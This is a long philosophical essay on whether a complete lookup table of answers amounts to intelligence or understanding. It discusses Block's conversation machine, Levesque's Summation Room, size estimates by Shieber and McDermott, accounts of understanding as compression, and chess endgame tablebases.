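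Neither score shows what the model has learned about a particular environment. It might have learned the designer's rule, a different rule that works equally well on the levels it played, or a collection of tactics with no single rule behind them. Testing it on harder levels could distinguish some of these possibilities. To distinguish the others, researchers would have to remove parts of a very large model and see which abilities disappear together, as Nanda and colleagues did with a very small one.

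## A lookup table that answers every question

Even a perfect score would not show how a system produced its answers. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would use a lookup table to reply sensibly to anything a person typed to it for an hour, and argues that it would have no intelligence at all.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. He argues against the view that intelligence consists in behaving in the right way, which many people associate with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

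Block begins by improving the view he wants to attack. Intelligence cannot be defined as passing the test, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A machine might also pass once by luck, and an intelligent person might fail because they are paralysed or don't want to answer. Block therefore drops the judge's verdict and assumes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define a "sensible" reply. The improved view is that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

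### The argument

Block's argument against this view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In an hour, a judge can type only a finite number of different sequences of remarks.
2. A machine could therefore store a sensible reply for every point that such a conversation might reach.
3. This machine would have the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge typed.
4. The machine would not be intelligent.
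5. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block imagines a very large team of programmers who write out every hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, and so on.

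A smaller version stores only one reply for each point in the conversation, so the possible conversations form a tree that branches only when the judge speaks. Suppose the judge has three sentences to choose from and takes four turns. There are 3 possible openings, 9 sequences of two remarks, 27 of three and 81 of four, so the machine needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 replies. An hour of English needs vastly more, but the machine works in the same way. Each instance is the conversation so far, and the table stores a reply for each.

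The argument requires a finite number of instances. A complete table of conversations of every length is impossible, as is a complete table of parity for strings of every length. But any fixed limit on length keeps the number finite, so Block can extend the machine's conversation from an hour to a year or a lifetime.

Block also extends the lookup table from typing to behaviour in general. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures of a given size, and so finitely many films of a given length. If the Martians were otherwise like us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. Programmers could in principle list every film such a Martian might see, with a sensible action for each, and build a robot that looked up what to do.

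Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. That person has to hear the questions, whereas the programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. Block therefore accepts that the machine, unlike the radio, can reply, but he does not credit it with any thought of its own.

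He calls his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. On this view, Martians could process information very differently from us and still be intelligent, as long as they did not do so by looking up stored replies.

Someone who knows only English could use the same method, memorising the replies in Chinese and carrying on a brilliant conversation without understanding it. Block adds in a footnote that a person who memorised replies to look clever would still be intelligent in his sense, because forming such a plan takes thought. The question about such a person is therefore narrower than the question about the machine. She certainly has a mind, but she may not understand what her answers are about.

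### Objections to the verdict

One objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". We normally judge people's intelligence by what they say and do, and he adds a condition about what happens inside them. Block replies with a story about a man named Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets the first grandmaster open, copies that move against the second, waits for the second's answer, and plays it against the first. The grandmasters are really playing each other. Once we know this, we no longer think Jones is a genius, and we can say so using our ordinary concept of intelligence, which already allows that a performance can be misleading.

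The story answers the charge of redefinition, but Jones is more like the radio than the table. He needs two experts who are thinking during the game and would be helpless against a single opponent, so a behavioural test could expose him. The machine has no such weakness during its hour. Someone can therefore agree that Jones is no genius and still think the machine is intelligent.

Block rejects another objection, that a programmer could claim the credit for any machine's intelligence. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents helped to produce it. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation.

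In another footnote, however, Block says that the machine's real defect is that its information processing is "of the most elementary sort", not that its answers are borrowed. An identical machine created by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, although nobody had thought of its puns. This seems a better reason, because it concerns how the machine works now and not where it came from. Block admits that he can say little about the "richness" the machine lacks, except that it may involve applying abstract principles to problems. But he thinks a clear counterexample is enough. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

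A critic might also ask what Block would say if human brains turned out to work by looking up stored replies. Block answers that he might then have to call the machine intelligent, but he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would then exist and remain an atheist. Block thinks the evidence against brains working this way is overwhelming. Readers can easily come up with responses to his arguments, and it would be absurd to suppose that someone had recorded these in their brains beforehand.

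### The time limit

The programmers need to know how long the test will last, because the machine would eventually run out of replies if the judge could go on for as long as she liked. Block answers that if intelligence required passing tests of any length, no human being would be intelligent. Few people could pass a test that lasted ninety years, and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred.

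A defender of the behavioural view might reply that people stop because they get tired, run out of memory or die, and that their understanding of language has no such limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly separated what a person knows about addition from her resources for using it. Block concedes that people probably do have an unlimited capacity in this idealised sense and that the machine does not. But to describe the idealisation, the defender has to distinguish a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motives. That means talking about what goes on inside her, which a behaviourist wanted to avoid.

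This is a good reply to a behaviourist, but the concession matters to anyone comparing a table with a rule. The clerk who flags strings with an odd number of ones stops at some string length because she is tired or has made a mistake, and she could handle longer strings with more time and paper. Someone using a finite table stops because it has no more entries.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that Block misidentifies what makes the machine unintelligent. On this view, the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so the example actually supports a form of behaviourism.

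The machine does behave differently from a person. It stops replying when its hour is over. It has no information about events since the programmers finished, although Block says that they could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. If someone restarts the tree version and types the same remarks, it gives the same replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that judges must therefore not compare notes.

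The programmers could remove any one of these differences by making the table longer. For example, they could treat all the judges' conversations as one long conversation and store replies for that. Each extension only adds more stored replies of the same kind, which seems to favour Block, because if the machine's behaviour were the whole problem, each extension should bring it a little closer to intelligence. But every finite table has an end, so a behaviourist who counts what would happen after that point can always find some difference.

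### Adding twenty numbers

Block's machine is far too large to build. Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, argues that this matters, using a task much easier to analyse than conversation. He is replying to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese. Searle claims that he could memorise the whole book, reply like a native speaker, and still not understand Chinese. Levesque answers that this depends on the book's contents, which nobody knows.

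In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums. The person could use a book with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. They would use the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until they reached an entry that gives the sum.

Levesque agrees that someone who used this book would not be adding, even if they had memorised it. But the book needs 10^200 entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 entries. A book with 10^20 entries, which he considers about the limit of what people could store in 2009, would have only a one in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

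A different book, the size of a pamphlet, would contain the sums of all pairs of single digits and four short procedures for using them. To add 7 to 058, for instance, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and keeps the 5. They then look up the carried 1 and the next digit, 5, find 06, and keep the 6. Finally, they look up the carried 0 and the remaining digit, 0, which gives 065. The other procedures repeat this for each column of the twenty numbers and carry the surplus to the next column. Levesque claims that a person who memorises the pamphlet has really learned to add.

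The pamphlet also contains a lookup table, but its size doesn't determine whether someone is adding. A person with a better memory could learn the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers and work through two columns at a time. With a storage device for 10^20 sums, they could treat each ten-digit number as a single digit. In binary, a table with four entries is enough. Levesque counts all of these methods as addition because they take the problem apart, look up small sums and combine the results.

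However, if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, a person with the large storage device could look up the answer in one step. Levesque says that this person would not know how to add, even if they had memorised all 10^20 sums. They lack a method that extends to other lists. The pamphlet would need perhaps one more page to cover lists of any length, while a complete table covers only the lists it was made for. Strictly speaking, a person with the original pamphlet knows only how to add twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says we extend them a "courtesy" when we call this knowing how to add.

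### A rule without understanding

The Summation Room shows that a person who can answer for every list must have a rule. Any book that fits in the universe has far fewer entries than there are lists, so the person must use the same entries for many different lists. That means computing the answers from a description much shorter than the full table, as one does with a rule.

Levesque also claims that any such procedure would count as addition, however strange it was. He sees no alternative to taking the numbers apart and putting the answer together piece by piece. He compares this to a multiplication method from 1962 that needs far fewer steps than the one children learn but is still multiplication. The neural network that added numbers by turning around a circle would presumably also qualify. Levesque does not prove that every such procedure would, but "addition" seems the best name for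 a general method that always gives the right sum.

It doesn't follow that the person understands addition, and Levesque himself says that someone who memorises the pamphlet may not realise that they are adding. They may never have heard of addition, and the pamphlet could be written in unfamiliar symbols instead of digits. Such a person could not use the results to check whether they had enough money for twenty purchases. BE and IH, the patients who had lost parts of the multiplication table, understood arithmetic much better than that person would, although they would have made more mistakes.

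This leaves a gap in the reply to Searle. Levesque says he does not need to distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding what someone says and being intelligent. His argument shows that producing the right answers requires a procedure. He infers that unrestricted conversation in Chinese, which is far more complicated than adding, could not be the result of a trick either. But Searle never said his book was a table. He could accept that it contains a great many rules and still deny that following them would give him any understanding of Chinese. To answer him, Levesque would have to show that using the right rules is enough for understanding, and the pamphlet suggests that it is not.

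The argument also assumes that any list may turn up. If people kept sending the same thousand lists, a table of a thousand sums would be enough, and Valiant would call the other lists unnatural inputs. Some conversations are also more likely than others, so a small table could cover the most common greetings, but after a few turns a conversation usually differs from every earlier one.

### How much conversation fits in a table

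Block raises the objection that his machine would be too large. He takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations. The tree version stores only one reply for each sequence of the judge's remarks, so if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, it needs about 10^750 entries.

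The judge may also type nonsense, and the machine needs a sensible reply to that. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly made up of 10,000 common words, and estimates about 10^367 possible inputs for each turn. With about 50 exchanges in an hour, the tree has more than 10^17,500 points.

One of McDermott's examples shows why a table has to be so large. Suppose the judge first gives the name Pradeep and warns that a question about it will follow. The table needs a complete set of later replies for this opening, and separate sets for the same opening with "Fred" or "Michio". The sets may be identical except for the name. An ordinary program would store the name and use a single set of replies for everyone.

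Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks instead how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. At 200 words a minute and five bits of information per word, speech carries about 16.7 bits per second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. The longest conversation, in seconds, is therefore

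log₂(number of bits that the machine can store) / 16.7.

Shieber begins with a machine as large as the universe that stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10^−35 metres. This is far denser than any real storage. He then takes into account that signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply stored billions of light years away would arrive too late. Some theories of gravity imply a stricter limit on storage, which depends on a region's surface area and not its volume. His results are:

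| Storage | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
| One bit per Planck volume, with time for signals to travel | 27 seconds |
| Limit based on surface area, with time for signals to travel | 18 seconds |
| A ball with a radius of one mile, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds to the first figure. Shieber concludes that no memorising machine could pass anything that deserves to be called a Turing Test, and that the objection based on such machines is invalid.

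Block's main reply is that his machine only needs to be logically possible. If the concept of intelligence were just the concept of a capacity to reply sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. One coherent description of such a machine is enough to refute this account of intelligence, even if nobody could build the machine. Block also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the table could fit inside a human head. That would remove the storage limit used in Shieber's calculation, but Block's main reply does not depend on it.

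Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, had already granted that Block is "right in principle". He notes that people who reject the Turing Test think of intelligence as something like a cold, which has a hidden cause and symptoms that a person can fake, while people who accept the test think of intelligence as more like fluency in Italian. It would be silly to say that someone who has just talked for an hour in perfect Italian was only pretending to be fluent. A person who had memorised a reply to every Italian remark would be pretending in this way, but no such person could exist.

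Shieber therefore proposes that passing the test is a statistical proof of intelligence, not a logical one. A pass leaves a tiny chance of error, since a monkey at a typewriter might produce sensible replies by luck, and it relies on weak assumptions about what is physically possible. He says that this defeats only Block's argument, and that a machine that passes might still not be intelligent for some other reason.

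### Efficiency and minds

An obvious way to revise the behavioural view is to require that a machine reply efficiently. In a version that Block attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block answers that this version already accepts psychologism, because it adds a condition on how the machine works.

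He also thinks the condition is unclear. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, because human brains may also use methods that work only for problems of limited size. The calculations by McDermott and Shieber make it look unlikely that a complete table could meet the weaker condition, but people might still fail the stronger one.

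Aaronson instead uses the lookup table to answer people who say that no computer could ever pass the Turing Test. Suppose two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is sure that the other is conscious. A table of replies for every exchange of this length would be far too big for the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a computer could in principle produce the same replies. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass must therefore make a claim about resources, for example that every program that passes needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the length of the test. Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this claim, and saw little hope of proving it with the mathematics of 2011.

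Aaronson adds that many critics of Searle say a giant table would understand nothing, but a compact program with the same replies would understand, because to be so compact it would need to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting, but points out that it would give the difference between polynomial and exponential growth "metaphysical significance". Of two systems that gave exactly the same answers, one would have a mind because it was efficient. He is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter".

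His caution seems right. A small program that can answer an enormous number of questions must use the same parts for many of them, so its size is good evidence about how it works. But it would be strange if its small size itself gave it a mind. A pocket calculator answers far more questions than it could store answers to, yet few people think it understands arithmetic.

Block also imagines a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the movements of all the particles in your body. It could run for a decade on the same equipment it needs for an hour, so it need not involve an exponential explosion. Block suspects that it still would not be thinking, though he admits he has not fully argued for this.

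Elsewhere in the same essay, Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge may mean having an internal method for answering a large, possibly unlimited, set of questions in a reasonable time. Someone with a complete table could meet this condition for a large finite set, since looking up an entry can be quick, but not for an unlimited one. As with Levesque's courtesy, whether she counts as knowing depends on whether we consider questions outside the table.

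### Turning a program into a table

McDermott is not convinced that a complete table would be unintelligent. He first asks where the table could have come from. If actors had written the replies, the table would only pass on their thoughts. An actor who answered the judge live would clearly be cheating. The actors could work one turn ahead, with 10^367 of them each preparing a reply to one possible remark, but the judge would still be talking to actors. The same is true if they work two turns ahead or prepare the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough to matter.

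McDermott then describes a way to make the table without actors. Suppose a computer program thinks and talks like Aunt Bertha. Programmers often use software that rewrites a program to make it faster without changing what it does. Such software could create a separate branch for each remark the judge might type first, and work out the program's reply in each branch beforehand. It could do the same for every later remark until the end of the hour. The result is a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that", which is Block's table. McDermott argues that people who doubt that the original program is intelligent don't need Block's machine, because they already believe that no program that passes the test is intelligent.

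Each step is mechanical and leaves the replies unchanged. McDermott finds no step at which the program could plausibly stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table. The argument is meant to show that we cannot simply dismiss the possibility that a table is intelligent. It doesn't prove that any table is, since nobody has shown that the original program would be.

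McDermott also thinks the usual intuition comes from comparing the machine to the wrong thing. Someone who can find square roots only by looking them up does not fully understand them. But that person corresponds to the small mechanism that searches the table, and McDermott thinks we should ask about the whole system. This argument removes one reason for calling the machine unintelligent, but it gives no reason to think the whole system has what the mechanism lacks.

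The program starts with a single record that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and every reply that mentions his name depends on it. This record disappears as the software rewrites the program into a table. McDermott explains that the rewriting works out all the effects of such records in advance, until the finished table no longer needs them. Changing the original record to "Harry" would change all the relevant replies, whereas changing one entry in the table would leave "Herb" in the others. By Davies's revision test, only the original program's replies have a common source.

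This loss is gradual, because each step removes some of the connections between replies. Something can be lost even if there is no definite point at which intelligence disappears, just as a person can go bald even though no single hair makes the difference. It is harder to say whether the thing lost is intelligence, but a common source for many replies would be at least part of the richness that Block could not describe.

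McDermott's stronger point about the tree of conversations is that any computer running for an hour can pass through only finitely many states, so a tree can represent everything it might do in that time, whether it remembers and reasons or just looks things up. Having a finite number of possible replies therefore doesn't make a system a lookup table. That depends on how it gets from one point in the tree to the next. Block avoids this problem by telling us how his machine works, which an observer could not learn from the tree alone.

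### Possible tables and tables that could exist

The calculations about size do not undermine Block's conclusion about possible tables. A LessWrong user posting as NedBlock (2010) accepts that nobody could build the machine, but replies that this does not weaken an argument about concepts. A complete table and a system with rules could give the same replies to every remark within some limit, so the replies do not logically guarantee that rules produced them. Block's further conclusion about intelligence also depends on the table having none, which seems plausible, though McDermott disputes it.

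This conclusion matters most to someone who wants to define intelligence by behaviour. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who say that Turing was not proposing a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test is thinking, so an impossible machine is not a counterexample.

A physical system that can reply sensibly to anything a judge might type for an hour cannot be using a complete table, because no such table would fit in the universe. It must reuse what it stores across conversations, as the pamphlet reuses its sums of single digits. Today's language models run on ordinary computer hardware, so they cannot be complete tables of conversation.

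A system could still have memorised a great deal. Block suggests combining a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and points out that real people often ramble, misread questions or lose interest. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how such tricks could substantially reduce the 10^17,500 entries without solving the hard problems of language and knowledge. That seems right if the judge is free to ask anything and asks searching questions. It is less reassuring about short or polite conversations, where Weizenbaum's few tricks were enough to fool people.

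The argument from size also does not apply when the instance set is small. The parity table for three-bit strings has eight lines, a child can memorise the multiplication table, and complete tables exist for some chess endgames. In these cases, a person or machine that always answers correctly may have a rule or only the table, and we cannot tell which from the number of right answers.

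## Knowing every answer, knowing the rule and understanding

Someone who has memorised the eight-line parity table knows eight separate facts, such as that 001 is a member and 011 is not. She may still not know that every member has an odd number of ones, or even that there are only eight strings to learn.

### Knowing that the list is complete

Bertrand Russell argued that a general fact never follows from particular facts alone. In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism* (1918), he imagines that you have recorded every particular fact in the universe, such as "This is white". Your description is still incomplete until you add that these are all the particular facts there are. That statement is itself a general truth, so it does not follow from the list.

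Proof by going through cases has the same gap. Russell gives "All men are mortal" as an example of a general proposition. Someone who checks men one at a time cannot conclude this unless she knows that she has checked every man. Likewise, if F(x) is a claim about a string x, the eight statements F(000), F(001), ..., F(111) do not imply that F(x) is true for every x in the instance set X. The inference also needs the premise that every x in X is one of those eight strings.

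For three-bit strings, it is easy to establish the premise that the table is complete, since two choices for each bit make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strings. But a person who fills in a table from random examples may write the last line, and so know every answer, without realising that she does. If nothing new has turned up for a long time, she has good evidence that her table is complete, but a very rare instance could still be missing.

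Even someone who knows that her table of three-bit strings is complete has to think of counting the ones before she can notice the pattern. Once she has checked all eight lines, she knows that the members are exactly the strings with an odd number of ones, but her only grounds are those eight cases. An engineer who set up the parity check knows the same thing because she chose the rule and worked out the answers from it. If somebody adds a fourth bit, the engineer can say what the answers should be, whereas the person who found the pattern in the table has to guess that it continues.

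### Truths, skills and reasons

A person who knows a general truth about the strings may still sort them wrongly, because she may miscount the ones. The person with the table sorts without mistakes but may know no general truth about the strings.

Neither of them needs to understand why an answer is right. Someone who understands can at least explain that 111 is a member because it has three ones and three is odd. Someone who understands more can also explain why engineers use this concept to catch errors. Changing one bit changes the number of ones by one, so it always changes the answer.

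The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related contrast between knowledge and understanding. You can know that it is raining just by looking, and still know very little about why it is raining or when it will stop. The things people try to understand seem more structured and interconnected, and understanding them usually takes more work. Each line of a memorised table is like the fact about the rain, in that someone could forget the line for 001 and still know all the others.

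### The case for saying that the table is enough

The best argument that a complete table leaves nothing out has three premises:

1. A concept is its extension.
2. A complete table fixes the extension.
3. Whoever can use the table to sort instances has the concept.

It follows that a person who has memorised a complete table and can use it has the concept. This argument is stronger than it may look, because learning theory defines a concept by its extension and many everyday concepts seem to involve little more than sorting. For example, most people can tell red from orange by looking but could not state a rule for doing so.

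In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) defends a general account of this kind, on which a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise its instances. If X contains only the eight strings, the person with the table recognises the concept's instances as well as anyone could, so by this standard she grasps the concept fully.

An opponent can object that identifying a concept with its extension settles the dispute by definition. The definition is harmless in a theory about error rates, but the dispute is about whether somebody who has the answers without the rule lacks anything. If "concept" means only the answers, she has the whole concept even though she lacks the rule. Evans's two speakers make it hard for a defender to insist that there is nothing to have beyond the answers, because they gave the same meanings to the same sentences but would forget them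 in different patterns.

A table fixes a concept's extension only for a given instance set, and the user needs Russell's extra premise to know that it does. People who use the word "odd" normally intend it to apply to numbers of any size, and no finite table fixes its extension over all of them. This objection doesn't apply where everyone agrees that X is finite and knows what it contains.

The premise about use is the weakest. A person with the printed table in her pocket can sort every string, and so can a person who phones a friend who has it. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, denies that knowing whom to ask about a subject amounts to understanding it, and says much the same about only knowing which button starts a program. If these people lack the concept, then having it takes more than being able to produce the right answers. Memorising the table would then have to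 give her the concept, but it only moves the list from her pocket into her head.

On Strevens's account, understanding why something happens requires both having a correct explanation and grasping it. A table of answers contains no explanation, so the account gives little further support to the claim that its user understands. The argument therefore shows that she has competence on X and has the concept in the learning-theory sense, but not that she knows the rule or understands the answers.

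### Explaining and drawing conclusions

The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of understanding in her 2016 paper "Understanding Why". According to Hills, people who understand why something is true can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in similar but not identical cases.

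By this account, the person with a plain table does not understand why 111 is a member, because she has no reason to offer. She can still say what the answer would have been with a 0 in the middle, by looking up 101 and finding "no". But she cannot explain why the change made a difference, because all she has is two lines with different answers.

Now suppose her table also has a column of reasons, which she memorises too. The entry next to 111 is "three ones, and three is odd". She can give the right reason for every string in X. If she is given only the reason, she can search the column for "three ones" and read off the answer. We could add more columns with explanations worded differently, and for any finite set of questions, some table is large enough to hold the replies.

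This is a smaller version of Block's machine. Hills can reply that reciting a reason is different from drawing a conclusion from it. This is a good reply, but it makes understanding depend on how a person reaches her answers. By a list of abilities that mentions only the answers, the larger table would count as understanding.

Philosophers disagree about whether such abilities make understanding different from knowledge. Sullivan argues in *Understanding* that they are the same abilities people use in ordinary knowledge of facts, and are not practical know-how. Morita (2024) replies that a person needs some abilities before she can know a fact, but gains new ones when she comes to understand why it is true. The table fits Morita's description quite well, because learning the line for 111 requires an ability to read and remember strings, and the only new ability it gives is answering for 111.

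Paulina Sliwa disagrees with Hills. According to Palmira (2019), *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Sliwa thinks that a person understands why something is true if and only if she has enough knowledge of why it is true. Someone with the plain table has no such knowledge, so Sliwa and Hills should agree that she doesn't understand. They may disagree about someone who got the column of reasons from a reliable teacher, since she seems to know why each string has its answer. Whether she understands, on Sliwa's view, depends on how much knowledge is enough.

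Palmira argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. An example from Hills, which Wilkenfeld retells, supports the claim that knowledge is not necessary. A student learns from a book why Napoleon was a great general. Her history teacher, who is usually reliable, then tells her that Napoleon was not a great general. If she ignores the teacher, she still understands why Napoleon was great, but she arguably no longer knows why, because she has disregarded good evidence that he wasn't.

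### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld starts with logic students who have just crammed for an exam and might be able to recite more facts about logic than their teacher. One student Wilkenfeld knew had memorised an entire proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning it never leads from truths to a falsehood. If he had forgotten a single step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers a few central points and some general methods, and reconstructs the rest.

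Wilkenfeld claims that understanding consists in this ability to rebuild. One person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. For example, someone can rebuild a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 by remembering only that it alternates and starts with 0.

Someone who knows the parity rule therefore understands parity on ten-bit strings better than someone with the table, because the rule gives the same answers in less than half the space. The person with the table could come to understand parity equally well without forgetting the table. Wilkenfeld has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 and still understands multiplication, because he could also rebuild the table by repeated addition.

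A shorter description does not always bring understanding. Someone might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for the run, and memorise everything else. Wilkenfeld admits that this would not seem to help them understand the proof. He answers that understanding is a state of people, and that people would hardly ever store a proof this way. The kinds of compression people can use usually do involve some understanding.

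A footnote in Wilkenfeld's paper is directly relevant to complete tables. Suppose 22 measurements follow a simple curve with some random error, and a much more complicated curve fits them all closely. Remembering the simple curve and the exact error at each point would take more space than remembering the complicated curve. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding of "these data and no other", although most people would say the simple curve gives more understanding. The simple curve is better only for understanding how the data fit into the wider world.

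When the table is complete, we are interested only in the data it contains. Wilkenfeld's view then favours the shortest description a person can use, whether or not it relates to why the answers are what they are. The view also oddly implies that if a concept has no rule shorter than its table, nobody can understand it better than someone who has memorised the table.

### Freeborn's four conditions

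Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives an account that is meant to apply to machines as well as people. It concerns an agent that understands some property of a target system, such as the shape of a planet's orbit. The agent meets four conditions:

1. It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model systematically tracks the property without memorising it.
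3. Stable links, called bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to the parts of the target.
4. The agent can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe had precise records of where the planets had been, and could predict where they would be soon by filling in the gaps. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Newton then derived the ellipses from a law of gravity. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, so Brahe already had a little, Kepler had more, and Newton had more still.

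The condition about memorising relies on an idea from Daniel Dennett, who holds that a pattern in some data is real only if a description shorter than a full listing captures it and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn expresses this in terms of description length. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data D, L(H) the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D|H) the number of bits still needed to specify the data for someone who has H. The hypothesis compresses the data if

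L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D).

For parity on ten-bit strings, listing the answers in a fixed order takes 1,024 bits. The rule takes 408 bits and gives every answer, so the inequality holds. If ten of the answers broke the rule, naming each exception would take ten bits, and the total of about 508 bits would still be shorter than the list. If H is the table, L(H) is 1,024 and L(D|H) is zero, so the two sides are equal and the table compresses nothing.

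Freeborn regards compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A network trained to recognise animals in photographs might learn to rely on the background if certain animals always appear against grass in its training examples. This rule compresses the training data but fails when those animals appear somewhere else. For understanding, the compression has to capture regularities that also hold in other data from the same target.

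The table for three-bit strings is shorter than the rule, so by the inequality's measure the person who counts ones has compressed nothing. This is a strange result, because only she, and not the person with the table, can give a reason for her answers, just as with ten-bit strings. Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language matters little if the data are rich enough, but eight bits are probably too few.

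### A table that never meets new data

Freeborn objects to memorising mainly because it is fragile. A system that stores the details of its training data, including random errors, usually does worse on new data from the same source. This is called overfitting, and it is a good reason to distrust the table learner early in its training. It does not apply to a complete table of a fixed finite instance set. Any new sample contains only instances already in the table, and if the answers never vary, the table is right about all of them.

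Freeborn proposes a test for memorising that raises the same difficulty. We change features of an instance that should not affect the property and see whether the system's answer stays the same. For example, swapping two bits of a string does not affect its parity, so 001 and 100 should get the same answer. A complete table passes the test because it also lists the correct answer for each altered string.

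Freeborn also lets the test present the instance in a different but equivalent way. Suppose the strings arrive as letters, with a for 0 and b for 1. The person with the table and the person who counts ones are both stuck until they learn which letter stands for which digit. After that, both can continue as before.

Passing the test is necessary for understanding, but it does not prove that the table's owner understands. Freeborn suggests also checking whether a system's description grows in proportion to the number of different examples. But a table grows this way only until it is complete.

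Freeborn also says a system that passes the robustness test has probably achieved some compression, since storing every detail would leave it fragile. A complete table is an exception, because it is perfectly robust and compresses nothing. So the only ground for saying its owner lacks understanding is that the table doesn't compress. But compression was said to matter largely because it supports reliable prediction, and on this instance set no rule could predict more reliably than the table.

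Freeborn could reply that understanding requires more than reliable prediction. On Freeborn's account, an agent must derive its answers from a model of how the target works, and Freeborn grants that a lookup table can be useful for prediction in a limited domain without providing any understanding. This seems the better defence. It gives up the claim that memorising is bad because it fails on new cases, and relies instead on whether many answers have a common source. Evans's tests were designed to detect this difference, which exists even if no new case ever arises.

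### Perfect tables for chess endings

We can test these accounts on a real table, the chess endgame tablebase. This database gives the result, with perfect play by both sides, of every position with a small number of pieces. It also records some measure of how far away the win is, so a player who follows it never makes a mistake. The tables leave out positions in which a player can still castle (a special move of king and rook), but these hardly ever occur so late in a game.

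Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. These are the sizes of one widely used set, called Syzygy:

| Pieces | Positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 25.8 kilobytes |
| 4 | about 125 million | 4.3 megabytes |
| 5 | about 26 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | about 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | about 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |

Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo finished the seven-piece tables in 2018. Nobody has completed the eight-piece table, which would cover about 38 quadrillion positions. The chess site Lichess hosts about 1.3% of it and estimates that this part includes about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in practice.

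A computer builds the tables by working backwards. In the ending of king and queen against a lone king, turning or reflecting the board makes many positions equivalent, so the program needs to consider only ten squares for the lone king. With up to 60 squares for the other king and up to 62 for the queen, there are at most 37,200 arrangements.

The program first marks every position in which the lone king is in checkmate. It then marks each position from which the side with the queen can reach one of these in one move. Next it marks the positions in which every move by the lone king leads to a position already marked. It continues, one move further from checkmate each time, until it can mark no more positions. The unmarked positions are draws. With more pieces, a capture leads to a position in a smaller table, so the program has to build the smaller tables first.

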